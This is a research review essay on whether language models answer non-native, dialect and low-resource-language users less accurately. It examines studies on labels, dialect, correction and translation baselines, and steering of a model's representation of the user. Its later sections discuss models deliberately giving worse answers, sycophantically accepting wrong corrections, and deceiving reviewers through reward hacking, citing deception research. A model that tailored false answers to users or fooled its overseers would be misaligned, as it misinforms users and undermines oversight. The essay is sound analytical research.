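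Chance is a real possibility because the prompts come from so few people. Each participant wrote about 100 on average, and someone who writes confusing prompts will probably do it more than once. Suppose the participants' individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is only a guess. The standard error of the difference between 38 native and 86 non-native writers would then be

5 × √(1/38 + 1/86) ≈ 1 point,

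about as large as the writer effect itself. The label effect doesn't have this problem. Every prompt went to the model with both labels, so differences between writers cancel out.

### Asking the model to guess first

In real conversations, nobody usually tells the model whether the user is a native speaker. The preprint therefore includes a condition in which the model first guesses, from the participant's text alone, whether the writer is native or non-native. In the same conversation, it then receives the full task with an instruction to take that guess into account.

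The table compares accuracy on the objective tasks with and without the guess. Its last column, calculated from the preprint's counts, gives the share of all prompts for which the model made a definite and correct guess. Each cell gives the result for native writers first, then for non-native writers.

| Model | Accuracy without guessing (%) | Accuracy after guessing (%) | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
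| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87 / 87 | 63 / 62 | 2 / 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 / 86 | 65 / 64 | 4 / 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 / 81 | 80 / 77 | 8 / 37 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 / 82 | 69 / 69 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-4o | 94 / 93 | 85 / 84 | 3 / 5 |

Guessing whether a writer was native made all five models less accurate, but four of them lost almost exactly as much for native writers as for non-native ones, so the extra exchange itself seems to have disrupted the answers. GPT-3.5 lost two points for native writers and four for non-native writers. It was also by far the most likely to call someone non-native, so it may have tailored some answers to its guesses, but the two-point difference could be due to rounding alone.

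The models rarely made a definite, correct guess. Qwen often declined to guess, and many of the wrong guesses were expressions of doubt. This isn't surprising, since participants contributed only 7 to 15 words to most tasks. When the GPT models explained a guess, they cited sensible clues such as British vocabulary, grammatical errors or awkward phrasing.

Reusens and colleagues conclude in the preprint that models perform even worse for non-native writers when they recognise them as non-native. The scores from cases where the model correctly guessed whether the writer was native hardly support this. GPT-4o scored 82% for both groups. Sonnet scored 52% for native writers and 51% for non-native ones, and Haiku did far better for non-native writers, with 66% compared with 47%. Only GPT-3.5 clearly fits the conclusion, with 75% for native writers and 72% for non-native ones.

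Even a large gap in these figures would be hard to interpret, because the non-native writers a model recognises are likely to be those whose prompts contain the most errors, and those prompts are also the easiest to misread. The published version omits this condition. The low success rates do not show that the models detected nothing about the writers, because a model can respond to a pattern in the wording without naming it when asked.

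### Dialect in the instruction only

Haq and Saldías avoid the problem of writers' different content by keeping the material the same and changing only the instruction. After each instruction, the model gets the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence to complete, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The study uses 2,219 of these fragments, about gender, race, religion and politics.

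Three of the six conditions state in standard English that the user is a White, Black or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. Two others give the instruction in African American English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") or Singapore English ("Eh, I need help with this leh"), with no stated identity. The control is a plain instruction in standard English with no stated identity.

Haq and Saldías use a factorial analysis, but they ran only six of the twelve conditions needed to cross three styles of instruction with four profiles (none, White, Black and Singaporean). For example, no condition combines Singapore English with a stated Singaporean or White identity. The experiment can estimate the effect of a stated identity in standard English and the effect of a dialect without a stated identity, but not what happens when dialect and stated identity agree or conflict.

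The missing conditions matter for the paper's main claim, that using a dialect makes a model less likely to refuse. All of the refusals came from Gemma 3 12B, since Qwen3-VL 8B had none. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, only 38 were outright, such as "I cannot". Haq and Saldías call the other 1,705 soft refusals, and these were distributed as follows:

| Condition | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
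| Black identity stated | 630 | about 29% |
| White or Singaporean identity stated | 848 in the two conditions together | about 19% |
| African American English | 116 | about 5% |
| Standard English, no identity | 95 | about 4% |
| Singapore English | 16 | under 1% |

Prompts in African American English got slightly more soft refusals than prompts in plain standard English, but fewer than prompts that state an identity. The paper's statistical model uses the second comparison, so the apparent benefit of African American English comes mostly from leaving out a biography. Prompts in Singapore English did get fewer soft refusals than the control, but their instruction also asks for an "answer", which may have made the task clearer.

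Stated identity also had its own effect. In the statistical model, changing one word to describe the user as Black instead of White raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Part of the rise from 4% to 29% therefore depends on which identity the user states, and a larger part seems to come from stating any identity at all.

"Refusal" is probably the wrong word for most of these replies. A typical soft refusal asks the user to provide the full prompt. The user has supplied only half a sentence, so the request is reasonable if the model didn't process the fragment as text to complete. Haq and Saldías argue that an identity-driven guardrail must be responsible, because 706 fragments got a completion in some conditions and a soft refusal in others. But an ambiguous fragment would probably produce mixed results too.

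If the model did misread the task, the stated identity made the misreading more common even though the task was the same. That doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the description of the user causes the difference, as in tailoring, but the reply fails because the model hasn't understood what the user wants. Repeating the experiment with complete questions would show whether the word "Black" still has an effect when the model has no missing information to ask for.

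For replies that completed the sentence, Haq and Saldías measure similarity to the Wikipedia original with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. Replies to users who said they were Black or Singaporean scored 0.008 and 0.010 lower, respectively, than replies to users who said they were White. Replies to prompts in Singapore English scored 0.007 higher than replies to prompts in plain standard English, and replies to prompts in African American English scored 0.003 lower. These differences are small on a scale where identical texts score 1.

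Similarity to the original is also a poor measure of accuracy. A reply that gives the wrong year for a conviction would still be very similar, while a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain might score lower. When the fragment was about anarchism in Algeria, one reply mentioned Berber and Arab communities and another mentioned anti-authoritarian thought. Both could be fair completions, so the difference doesn't show that one user was better informed.

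Haq and Saldías also describe an earlier result that points in the opposite direction. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect revealed it. So a dialect may do more harm than a label when a model is judging a person, but less when it is completing a sentence. Neither result is about learners of English. African American English and Singapore English have native speakers and consistent rules, whereas a learner's errors may vary from one sentence to the next.

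### A real conversation before a fixed question

The dialect instructions are artificial, and some read like imitations. Placing a real conversation before the question reveals something about the user more naturally. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, use 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, taken from a public collection that records each person's background. They put every conversation before every test question, so the wording of the final question stays the same whoever seems to be asking it.

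The questions are about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. The model must answer yes or no to all but the salary questions. A doctor checked that the right medical advice did not depend on the patient's background. Kearney and colleagues report the share of questions for which the answers differ significantly between groups of users.

Llama 3 70B gave significantly different answers to Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions. For both Llama 3 and Qwen3 32B, the share was above 50% in some subjects when Black users were compared with White users or women with men. Users' region of birth and region of residence, which are more closely related to whether someone is a native speaker, also changed the answers to at least half of the questions in some subjects. At a significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone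 would produce significant differences on about 5% of questions.

This is good evidence that something in the earlier conversation influences the answer to an unrelated question. But the difference could be significant without being large, because thousands of conversations per question make even a slight shift detectable. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain.

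The shifts are small when averaged across a whole subject. On the yes-or-no questions, the differences between genders and ethnic groups are generally within about 0.1 in log odds. A difference of 0.1 would change the probability of a "yes" from 50% to about 52.5%. Some individual questions may have shifted more, but in opposite directions that cancel out in the average.

Kearney and colleagues measure consistency, not accuracy. The study found that Black users are more likely than White users to be told to see a doctor, so the two groups are getting slightly different advice for no medical reason. The result doesn't show which group is getting worse advice. For questions with a definite answer, an accuracy gap could be calculated from the same data, but the study doesn't do this.

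The design can't fully establish the title's claim that the differences come from how people talk, because the conversations also differ in subject. One person may have asked about religion and another about a recipe, and some may have mentioned their age or where they live. Each conversation also contains the earlier chatbot's replies, which may have adapted to the user. A version of the experiment for non-native speakers could keep each conversation's content and correct only the user's English, then compare the answers to the same final question. If the answers still differed between native and non-native users, the grammar would not be the reason.

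## Does correcting or translating the question first close the gap?

If a model gives a learner a wrong answer because it can't follow the learner's English, correcting the English should bring the right answer back. A researcher could measure the correction baseline in four steps:

1. Score the model on a set of questions in standard English (S) and on the same questions in non-native English (X).
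2. Have a person or a second model correct the non-native versions without answering them. The corrector should not see the answer options, since anyone who recognises the right option may bend the question towards it.
3. Put each corrected question to the first model in a fresh session and score the answers (C). In the same session, the model would still see the original wording.
4. Calculate the share of the gap that the correction closed, (C − X) / (S − X).

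If a model scores 90% in standard English, 80% in non-native English and 88% after correction, the correction has closed 80% of the gap. Researchers should also run the standard questions through the corrector. If the model's score on those rises from 90% to 92%, some of the improvement comes from rewriting in general rather than from repairing a learner's mistakes.

Even a fully closed gap fits both misreading and tailoring, because correction also removes the mistakes that marked the writer as a learner.

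### Restoring the writer's identity

The solution is to correct the wording and then restore the user's identity with a label, such as "The user is a non-native speaker of English." The table shows the expected scores for Model M, which only misreads, Model T, which only tailors, and a new Model B, which misreads five questions in every hundred and tailors its answers to another five. All the numbers are invented.

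| Prompt | Model M | Model T | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native wording, no label | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Non-native wording, non-native label | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected wording, no label | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Corrected wording, non-native label | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The models differ only in the bottom row. Adding the label to the corrected question lowers the score by the amount of tailoring, which is 5 points for Model B. Correcting the question while keeping the label raises the score by the amount of misreading, also 5 points for Model B. The content of each question stays the same, which avoids the problem in the experiment by Reusens and colleagues, where native and non-native participants wrote different things.

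The label needs a matching "native" label as its control. It may also not affect the model the way broken grammar does. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which uses African American English as one cue to a user's race, makes the general point in its title. So even if the label has no effect on the corrected questions, the model could still be tailoring its answers to learners it recognises by their mistakes.

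### What can go wrong in the correction

An accuracy gap that remains after correction doesn't prove tailoring, because the corrector can misunderstand the question too. For example, a learner might ask, "Why water in mountain is boiling in more low temperature than water of sea?" A corrector might turn this into "Why does mountain water boil at a lower temperature than seawater?", which is grammatical but no longer asks about altitude. The answering model will then explain the effect of salt, and the gap will remain even though misunderstanding caused it.

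Language models also tend to change things that were not mistakes. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) reduces this by generating several corrections of the same sentence and keeping only the edits that most of them share. If three corrections of the mountain question all insert "does" but only one changes "water of sea" to "seawater", the vote keeps the first edit and drops the second. In the best case on one English test set, this method raised the correction score by more than 10 points. The score penalises needless edits more heavily than missed errors. Voting can't help when all the corrections share the same misreading.

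A corrector that also enriches the vocabulary could make some replies worse. When Zhou and colleagues broke down their FABLE results by task, more fluent prompts generally got better replies, but fiction prompts that used richer vocabulary got slightly worse ones.

An answer sometimes gets worse even when the question has been corrected accurately. *ViDia2Std* (2026) describes an experiment that rewrites Vietnamese dialect in standard Vietnamese before a machine translates it into English. Some of the final translations were worse than direct translations from the dialect. Mistakes in the standardised sentence caused only 17.5% of these cases, and inconsistent judgements by the model that graded the translations caused another 35.7%. In others, the translation system handled a correct standard sentence badly. Repeating each answer several times would show how much of this is chance.

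Correcting a question may not hide the writer's first language either. The classifier in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* recognised 88% of native Chinese speakers' older abstracts and 86% of those written since language models became common. For native Italian speakers, the figure fell from 82% to 64%. Not every recent abstract has been revised with a chatbot, but these results suggest that clues to a first language can remain after substantial editing. A researcher could train a similar classifier on the corrected questions. If it still identifies the learners, Model T could be using the same clues.

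### African American English, rephrased in the same prompt

The closest published experiments concern dialect. Putting a dialect into standard English standardises it rather than correcting it, but the logic of the test is the same.

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, had 13 speakers of African American English rewrite 1,216 problems from seven existing test sets. An earlier version of the paper had the title *One Language, Many Gaps*. These are some of the scores:

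| Model | Standard English (%) | African American English (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |

They then told the models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering it. Scores generally rose, but the models still scored lower on the dialect questions than on the standard questions without that instruction.

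Unlike a correction baseline, this approach has the model rephrase the question itself and answer it in the same reply. The model still sees the dialect, so it could tailor its answer to the speaker, and it can carry a misreading into the rephrased question. Scores also rose on the standard questions, which needed no rephrasing, and replies tended to get longer, so some of the benefit may come from writing more before answering.

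About 80% of GPT-4o's gap comes from one type of problem, in which the model has to find the shortest time needed to complete a set of steps when some can run in parallel. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of these in standard English but only 31.2% in dialect. When Lin and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step, it solved 76.2% in standard English and 66.2% in dialect. The questions were worded the same way, so GPT-4o could evidently understand many of those it had been getting wrong. The informal wording may have led it to answer without working through the steps. But the same instruction widened GPT-4's overall gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points.

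The school maths problems help to rule out information loss. On 150 problems from GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 93.3% in standard English and 94.7% in dialect, so nearly all the rewritten problems must still have contained what a solver needs. GPT-3.5 fell from 58.7% to 28.7% on the same problems, probably because it either misread them or responded differently to the dialect. By contrast, the program that imitates beginners' English lowered the GSM8K scores of strong and weak models alike to a shared ceiling.

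A few of the rewritten problems seem to be broken. In one, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and then sells "15 more boxes" on Sunday. The standard version presumably said 15 boxes, not 15 more. Lin and colleagues present GPT-4o's confusion over this problem as a reasoning failure, but a careful human reader would run into the same contradiction, and standardising a question like this can't fix it.

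Lin and colleagues also argue that poor comprehension can't be the only cause of the gap. They added typos to the standard questions until the text was as unpredictable to the model as the dialect was, and the larger models still did worse on the dialect. But two texts can be equally unpredictable without being equally hard to understand. A misspelled "Saturday" is easy to work out, whereas an unfamiliar construction may be ambiguous to the model.

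### Recovering answers without changing the question

Instructions can also restore some accuracy without changing the question's dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a model to convert 2,850 MMLU questions into African American English, then tested several prompts on GPT-4 Turbo. This is a different group from the one behind FABLE. Readability here is the Flesch score, which is higher for simpler text.

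| Prompt | Standard English (%) | African American English (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Readability gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5 | 71.8 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8 | 75.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Include cultural context | 81.9 | 74.5 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Recognise the dialect | 81.7 | 74.8 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Control the readability | 82.3 | 72.4 | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Combined | 83.6 | 78.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

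The combined prompt recovered 7 points of accuracy on unchanged questions, so the conversion can't have caused those errors by removing something essential. The prompt might have helped the model parse the dialect or discouraged it from tailoring its answers, and the scores are compatible with both explanations.

GPT-4 Turbo normally gave simpler explanations when the question was in dialect, which looks like tailoring. The readability prompt removed two-thirds of that difference in style but less than a tenth of the difference in accuracy, so the simpler language does not seem to have caused the wrong answers.

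The cultural prompt adds context that can include the user's race, yet accuracy on the dialect questions rose by 2.7 points. If the model gave worse answers whenever it learned that a user was Black, accuracy should have fallen. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because Zhou, Wan and colleagues wrote the prompt to help, and a bare statement of race could have a different effect.

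They also converted the dialect questions back into standard English and found that 93.7% kept their meaning. If the other 6.3% were unanswerable and GPT-4 Turbo had to guess among four options, its accuracy would fall by about 3.6 points (0.063 × 57.5), a third of the gap. They did not test how accurately the models answer the converted questions. Having the models do so in a fresh session would provide a correction baseline.

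Any such baseline has to count the answers that become wrong after correction as well as those that become right. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) shows how counting changes in only one direction can skew the result. One of its analyses covers only the questions that each model had answered correctly in standard English, so answers could only change from right to wrong. On MMLU, accuracy on those questions was 7 to 20 points lower in Singaporean and African American English, a larger drop than on the full set.

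Part of that steepness comes from how the questions were selected. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting 10 right by luck. If it guesses again, it will get only 2 or 3 of those 10 right. Its score on the 70 questions it first answered correctly falls from 100% to about 89%, even though the wording is unchanged. Selecting the questions that a model got wrong in non-native English would likewise produce a false recovery after correction.

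### The same questions in other languages

A translation baseline works the same way but changes the wording more. Parallel benchmarks, which contain the same questions in many languages, make the comparison possible. Two of the best known are *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) and *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested five open models on 257 science and technology questions in each of ten languages, taken from a smaller version of MMLU-ProX. These are some of the scores, in percent:

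| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Swahili, with English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6 | 65.6 | 31.8 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.0 | 76.5 | 53.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.9 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.9 | 80.8 | 69.0 | 81.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.4 | 77.3 | 66.9 | 77.0 |

The models scored at most about 2 points lower when asked in Spanish, but 10 to 36 points lower when asked in Swahili. The smallest model had the largest drop. These models date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best current systems, whose gaps may well be smaller.

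The last column comes from an unusual translation baseline. These models write out their reasoning, mostly in English, before replying in the user's language. Kang and colleagues wrote the start of that reasoning themselves, using a sentence in the model's voice that said it understood the question as follows, and then the benchmark's own English version of the question. The Swahili question stayed in the prompt.

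As in the bottom row of the earlier table, this removes the reading difficulty but leaves the sign of the user's background visible. Accuracy for Swahili nevertheless rose to within 4 points of English in every model except the smallest, so tailoring to Swahili speakers is unlikely to explain much of the original gap. An opening in fluent English might also make a model less likely to tailor its answer, but misunderstanding is the simpler explanation.

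The models' written reasoning also supports misunderstanding as the explanation. In one Swahili maths problem, Qwen3 4B wrote "This is confusing..." and then ignored a condition about a bad orange. A model that understood the problem and chose an easier answer for the user would have no obvious reason to write that or ignore the condition.

### Four places where an answer can fail

To answer a question in Swahili, a model has to understand it, recall any facts it needs, reason to an answer and write that answer in Swahili. Kang and colleagues estimate how much understanding, reasoning and writing each contribute to failures. To measure the effect of understanding, they add an English translation of the question. For writing, they take the answer from the model's reasoning instead of its final reply. If the reasoning contains the right answer and the reply doesn't, the failure happened in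 the writing.

Fixing one stage can change how much it helps to fix the other, so they average over both orders. If the scores are S₀ with no help, S_U with the translation, S_T with the answer taken from the reasoning, and S_UT with both, the contribution of understanding is

φ_U = ½[(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)].

The formula for writing swaps U and T. Any negative contribution counts as zero, and whatever remains of the gap goes to reasoning.

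On easy maths problems in Swahili, Qwen3 4B scored 29.3% with no help, 88.0% with the translation, 31.7% with the answer taken from the reasoning, and 90.1% with both. It scored 96.5% in English, its best of the ten languages, so the gap is 67.2 points. By the formula, failures of understanding account for 58.6 of those points (87%), writing for 2.3, and reasoning for the remaining 6.4.

A model might tailor its answer by working out the right one in its reasoning and then giving the user a simpler, false one. That would count as a writing failure, and these models rarely failed at the writing stage. But the method would miss tailoring that had already shaped the reasoning.

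Kang and colleagues' method could count some failures of recall as failures of understanding. A model that learned a bridge's opening date from English text might understand a Swahili question about the bridge perfectly and still fail to retrieve the date, because it has never seen the fact in Swahili. Adding an English version of the question could make the date easier to retrieve, and the method would count the improvement as better understanding. This matters little for school maths, which needs few facts, but on the science questions, some of what the method attributes to understanding could be recall.

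A researcher can separate the two with a few extra prompts. The model translates the Swahili question into English, and someone checks the translation. If the translation is right but the model still gets the date wrong in Swahili, it has understood the question. The researcher then asks for the date in English. A correct answer shows that the model has the fact but couldn't retrieve it when asked in Swahili, while a wrong one suggests that it never learned the date.

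*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) tests understanding in models that do not depend on English reasoning, because each had extra training to reason in one particular language. Each model received the same questions in that language and in English, and reasoned in its own language both times. English questions helped, and the benefit was about four times as large for the Swahili model as for those in three European languages. The researchers suggest this is because the underlying model had seen much less Swahili in its original training. Here too, an English question might aid recall as well as understanding.

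### Who does the translating?

The benchmark's reference translations show how well a model could do if it understood the question properly. Ordinary users don't have these, so their results depend on the translator. Kang and colleagues repeated the test with translations by GPT-4.1. Averaged over ten languages, Qwen3 4B's accuracy on easy maths rose from 81.1% to 89.4% with GPT-4.1's translations and to 91.9% with the reference translations. In Telugu, it rose from 69.9% to 80.5% and 87.7% respectively. Errors in GPT-4.1's translations probably explain most of the 7-point difference between the two Telugu results.

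A stronger model gains less from an imperfect translator. GPT-4.1's translations moved gpt-oss-20b's average on the same problems from 88.0% to 87.9%, while the reference translations raised it to 90.4%. A researcher who tried only GPT-4.1's translations might have concluded that gpt-oss-20b had no trouble understanding the original questions.

Having a model translate the question itself tests whether it can understand the question. If it translates correctly and answers the translation correctly in a fresh session, but gets the original wrong, it could understand the question and something else went wrong. A bad translation is direct evidence of a comprehension failure. Kang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between how well five models translated ordinary sentences from each language into English and their maths scores in that language, relative to each model's best language.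 We would expect a close match if translation ability limits the answers, but models are also likely to be better at everything in languages they have seen more often, which could also produce the correlation.

Translating only the questions that a model has misunderstood would save effort, if those questions can be identified. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal state of Qwen3 4B at the end of its reasoning. Translating the 19% of maths questions it flagged gave 83% of the improvement from translating all of them. On the science questions, translating 21% gave only 42% of the improvement.

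Asking the model whether it had understood worked much less well. For gpt-oss-20b on the maths problems, this method's balanced accuracy was 50.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A model that doesn't detect its own misreadings is unlikely to ask a learner what they meant.

### From Swahili to learners' English

The models in the Swahili experiments weren't told who was asking, so the results show that misunderstanding can greatly reduce a model's accuracy without any stated identity. A question in Swahili still gives the model a clue about its writer, as a learner's grammar does, so it matters that Kang and colleagues left the original question in the prompt. None of the experiments described here is the equivalent test for learners' English, which would keep the learner's question in the prompt and begin the model's reasoning with a correct version of it.

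The size of the loss in Swahili doesn't carry over to learners' English. Models are trained on far more English than Swahili, including English with mistakes, so learners' English may be closer in difficulty to Spanish than to Swahili. On the easy maths problems, which overlap with a translated version of GSM8K, Qwen3 4B scored 96.5% in English and 93.9% in Spanish. Yet when a program rewrote GSM8K in the English of a Spanish-speaking beginner, the much larger Qwen2.5 72B lost 25 points. The models and the exact questions differ, but a model that can follow a problem in Spanish should probably also be able to follow it in a Spanish speaker's simple English, so this is another reason to suspect that the rewritten problems lost information.

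It also suggests that beginners in English whose first language is Spanish, or another language that models handle well, may get better answers by asking in that language than in English.

### Faulty translations and local knowledge

A parallel benchmark can contain bad translations, and Kang and colleagues' German results look suspicious for this reason. Even with the reference translation, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.5% of the easy maths problems in German, compared with 88.8% in Swahili. Qwen3 8B solved 89.3% in German and 93.3% in Swahili. Neither model is likely to find German harder to understand than Swahili. Some of the German problems may contain errors that conflict with the English version, or the scoring program may mishandle German number formats. The stage analysis would count either fault as a failure of reasoning, because it assigns to reasoning everything that the other stages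 don't explain.

Questions tied to one culture cause a different problem. A benchmark translated from English may contain Swahili questions about American law, which a model is more likely to have read about in English. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two responses. For Global-MMLU, professional and community annotators labelled questions as culturally sensitive or culturally agnostic, so researchers can score the two groups separately. The Include benchmark uses questions from local exams instead of translations. These are more relevant to each language's speakers, but the questions differ between languages, so a lower score may only mean that one country's exams are harder.

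The right answer to some questions depends on who is asking. The answer to "What is the emergency number?" depends on the country, and the language of the question is a clue to which country that is. Translating the question into American English may lead the model to answer 911, which would count as correct on a benchmark built in the United States but could be useless to the person who asked. Correcting a learner's English can remove the same kind of clue. For these questions, correction or translation may raise the model's score while making its answer worse for the user.

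## What evidence would show that a worse answer was deliberate?

Suppose a model tells a learner of English that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because mountain air is cold, but tells everyone else, correctly, that air pressure falls with height. Calling the false answer deliberate means making five claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | What could still explain a positive result |
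|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on who seems to be asking | Keep the question fixed and swap the learner's profile for a placebo | Confusion about the task, or a safety rule |
| The model understood the question | Leave the profile in and have the model restate the question | A mistake made after understanding it |
| The model had the correct answer available | Ask the same question many times for different users | A profile that makes the fact harder to recall |
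| The difference runs through the model's internal representation of the user | Change that representation and leave the text alone | Side effects of the change |
| The worse answer serves an end | Change what the answer could gain | A different end from the one tested |

The restatement should come from a separate session, because a model that rephrases a question before answering it may answer better.

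If a model answers a native speaker correctly and a learner wrongly just once, that is weak evidence that the worse answer was deliberate. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time for everyone will produce this result in 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4), and the reverse just as often. It would be much more convincing if the model answered correctly 19 times out of 20 for the native speaker and 3 times out of 20 for the learner.

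Even then, the profile may have made the fact harder to recall. A researcher can check by leaving the learner's profile in the prompt and asking what a physics textbook would say. If the model gives the right explanation, it can recall the fact despite the profile.

To test for a goal such as winning approval, a researcher could tell the model that the learner will check the reply against an answer key before rating it. The model should then give fewer false answers meant to please the learner. But the goal may also come from the model's training, in which case an instruction in the prompt might not change its answers.

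### What different explanations predict

Three mechanisms could make a model less accurate for learners, and they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Before preference training | When the profile is in perfect English | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model imitates text in which unskilled questions get poor answers | Gap already present | Gap shrinks | Poor in style as well as content |
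| Raters who could not check the facts rewarded false answers | No gap | Gap remains | A popular misconception |
| The model simplifies and loses accuracy | Little or no gap | Gap remains | A half-truth that leaves out a condition |

*AI Deception*, which presents sandbagging as imitation, also describes a result from Perez and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Sycophancy increased with model size but not with more reinforcement learning. This favours imitation over preference training as the cause of sycophancy, though agreeing with someone's politics may have a different cause from getting a science question wrong.

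Whether preference training could produce a gap between users depends partly on whether raters judged replies to their own questions. If people who know little physics write the questions and also rate the replies, training can link their way of writing to the false answers they prefer. Their mistakes should lower accuracy for everyone if they instead rate replies to strangers' questions.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may also discourage a model from answering people it might misinform. This would produce refusals and hedging, as in Claude's replies to the Russian villager, but not confident false statements.

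Simplification is a poor explanation for errors on multiple-choice questions. The model only has to pick one of the given answers, and simpler wording doesn't change which one is correct. In the experiment on African American English, an instruction to control readability removed most of the difference in style but little of the difference in accuracy. Simplification seems more likely in open-ended replies, where "cold air" is shorter and simpler than an explanation of pressure.

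Stereotypes could contribute to any of these mechanisms. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers perceive non-native speakers as less educated, less intelligent and less trustworthy, and a model could learn the same associations from what people write. But a stereotype would explain only what the model infers about the user, not why that inference leads to a worse answer.

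If a model gives foreigners worse answers only because it infers that they have little schooling, stating the user's schooling should remove the difference between nationalities. Claude 3 Opus's SciQ scores with the matched biographies fit this for the educated users. For the less educated users, however, it was far less accurate for the Iranian than for the American. Both biographies stated that the user had little schooling, so nationality must have mattered in some other way, perhaps by triggering refusals.

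Of these explanations, the one based on raters comes closest to deliberate tailoring, because raters approve of the false answer itself. When a model simplifies an answer to be understood, the lost accuracy is a side effect. Imitation requires only that the model predict the next word.

### Can imitation be deception?

*AI Deception* argues that imitation can still count as deception, which it defines as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. Training rewards a language model for predicting how a text will continue rather than for accuracy, so when the model predicts a common misconception, the reader ends up with a false belief.

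This definition doesn't require the model to want anything. The survey acknowledges that a model may not "know" it is producing false beliefs, and that only some of the cases it covers are best explained by the model representing what the user believes. The survey focuses on risk, and a learner who believes the cold-air explanation is equally misinformed whatever caused the answer.

An obvious objection is that imitation fully explains the false answer without any intent, so calling it deception adds nothing. *AI Deception* responds to some versions of this objection. Even if a model only plays roles, as one group of critics holds, it can learn to play deceptive ones. Even if it is a "stochastic parrot" that predicts words without understanding them, its predictions can still be honest or deceptive, and researchers can test which they are.

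The phrase "as a means" is a harder problem for the argument. When a model imitates a poor answer, its prediction is just as good whether or not the learner believes the answer, or anyone even reads it. The survey's own example of a simulated robot hand fits the definition much better. Human reviewers were supposed to reward the system for grasping a ball, but it learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera. It earned the reward because the reviewers falsely believed it had grasped the ball. Preference training works the same way when raters can't check an answer.

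The definition may also cover too much. Every language model is trained partly to predict the next word, including the hypothetical Model M, which only misreads questions. If that training is enough to make a systematic error deceptive, Model M is deceiving its users when it talks about salt.

Whether a worse answer was deliberate also affects which remedies would work. *AI Deception* recommends "AI lie detectors", which compare a system's output with its internal representation of the truth. Such a detector could catch a model that represents air pressure as the right explanation but gives the learner another one. It would not flag a model that misread the question, and it might not flag one that imitated a poor answer without ever representing the correct one.

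### Changing the user inside the model

A prompt can't change the apparent user without changing some text, but researchers can intervene on the model's internal state instead. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates a trait from these numbers:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩),

where x is the list of activations, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ turns their weighted sum into a probability. Steering then pushes the activations towards a trait by replacing x with x + Nv, where v is a direction associated with the trait and N is the strength of the push.

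In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how LLaMa2Chat-13B represents its users. They had language models role-play thousands of conversations with users of different ages, genders, education levels and economic status. Their best probes identified the assigned education level in 96% of held-out conversations. They then steered the model towards opposite traits and had GPT-4 judge which of two replies suited which user. For education, GPT-4 was right on all 30 questions, where guessing would average 50%.

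So the model's representation of the user affects the reply even when the text is identical. But the researchers chose questions whose answers might reasonably vary, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and they scored how well the replies suited the user, not whether they were accurate. In one example that does involve a fact, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low economic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

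*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same model and method to measure correctness. In each of 1,000 school maths problems, the conversation already contains a correct answer from the model, and the user replies confidently that a different answer is right. A follow-up pilot reverses the roles, so that the model's first answer is wrong and the user's correction is right. The table shows how often the model accepted the correction:

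| Steering | Wrong correction accepted | Right correction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Equally large push in a random direction | no change | 85% |

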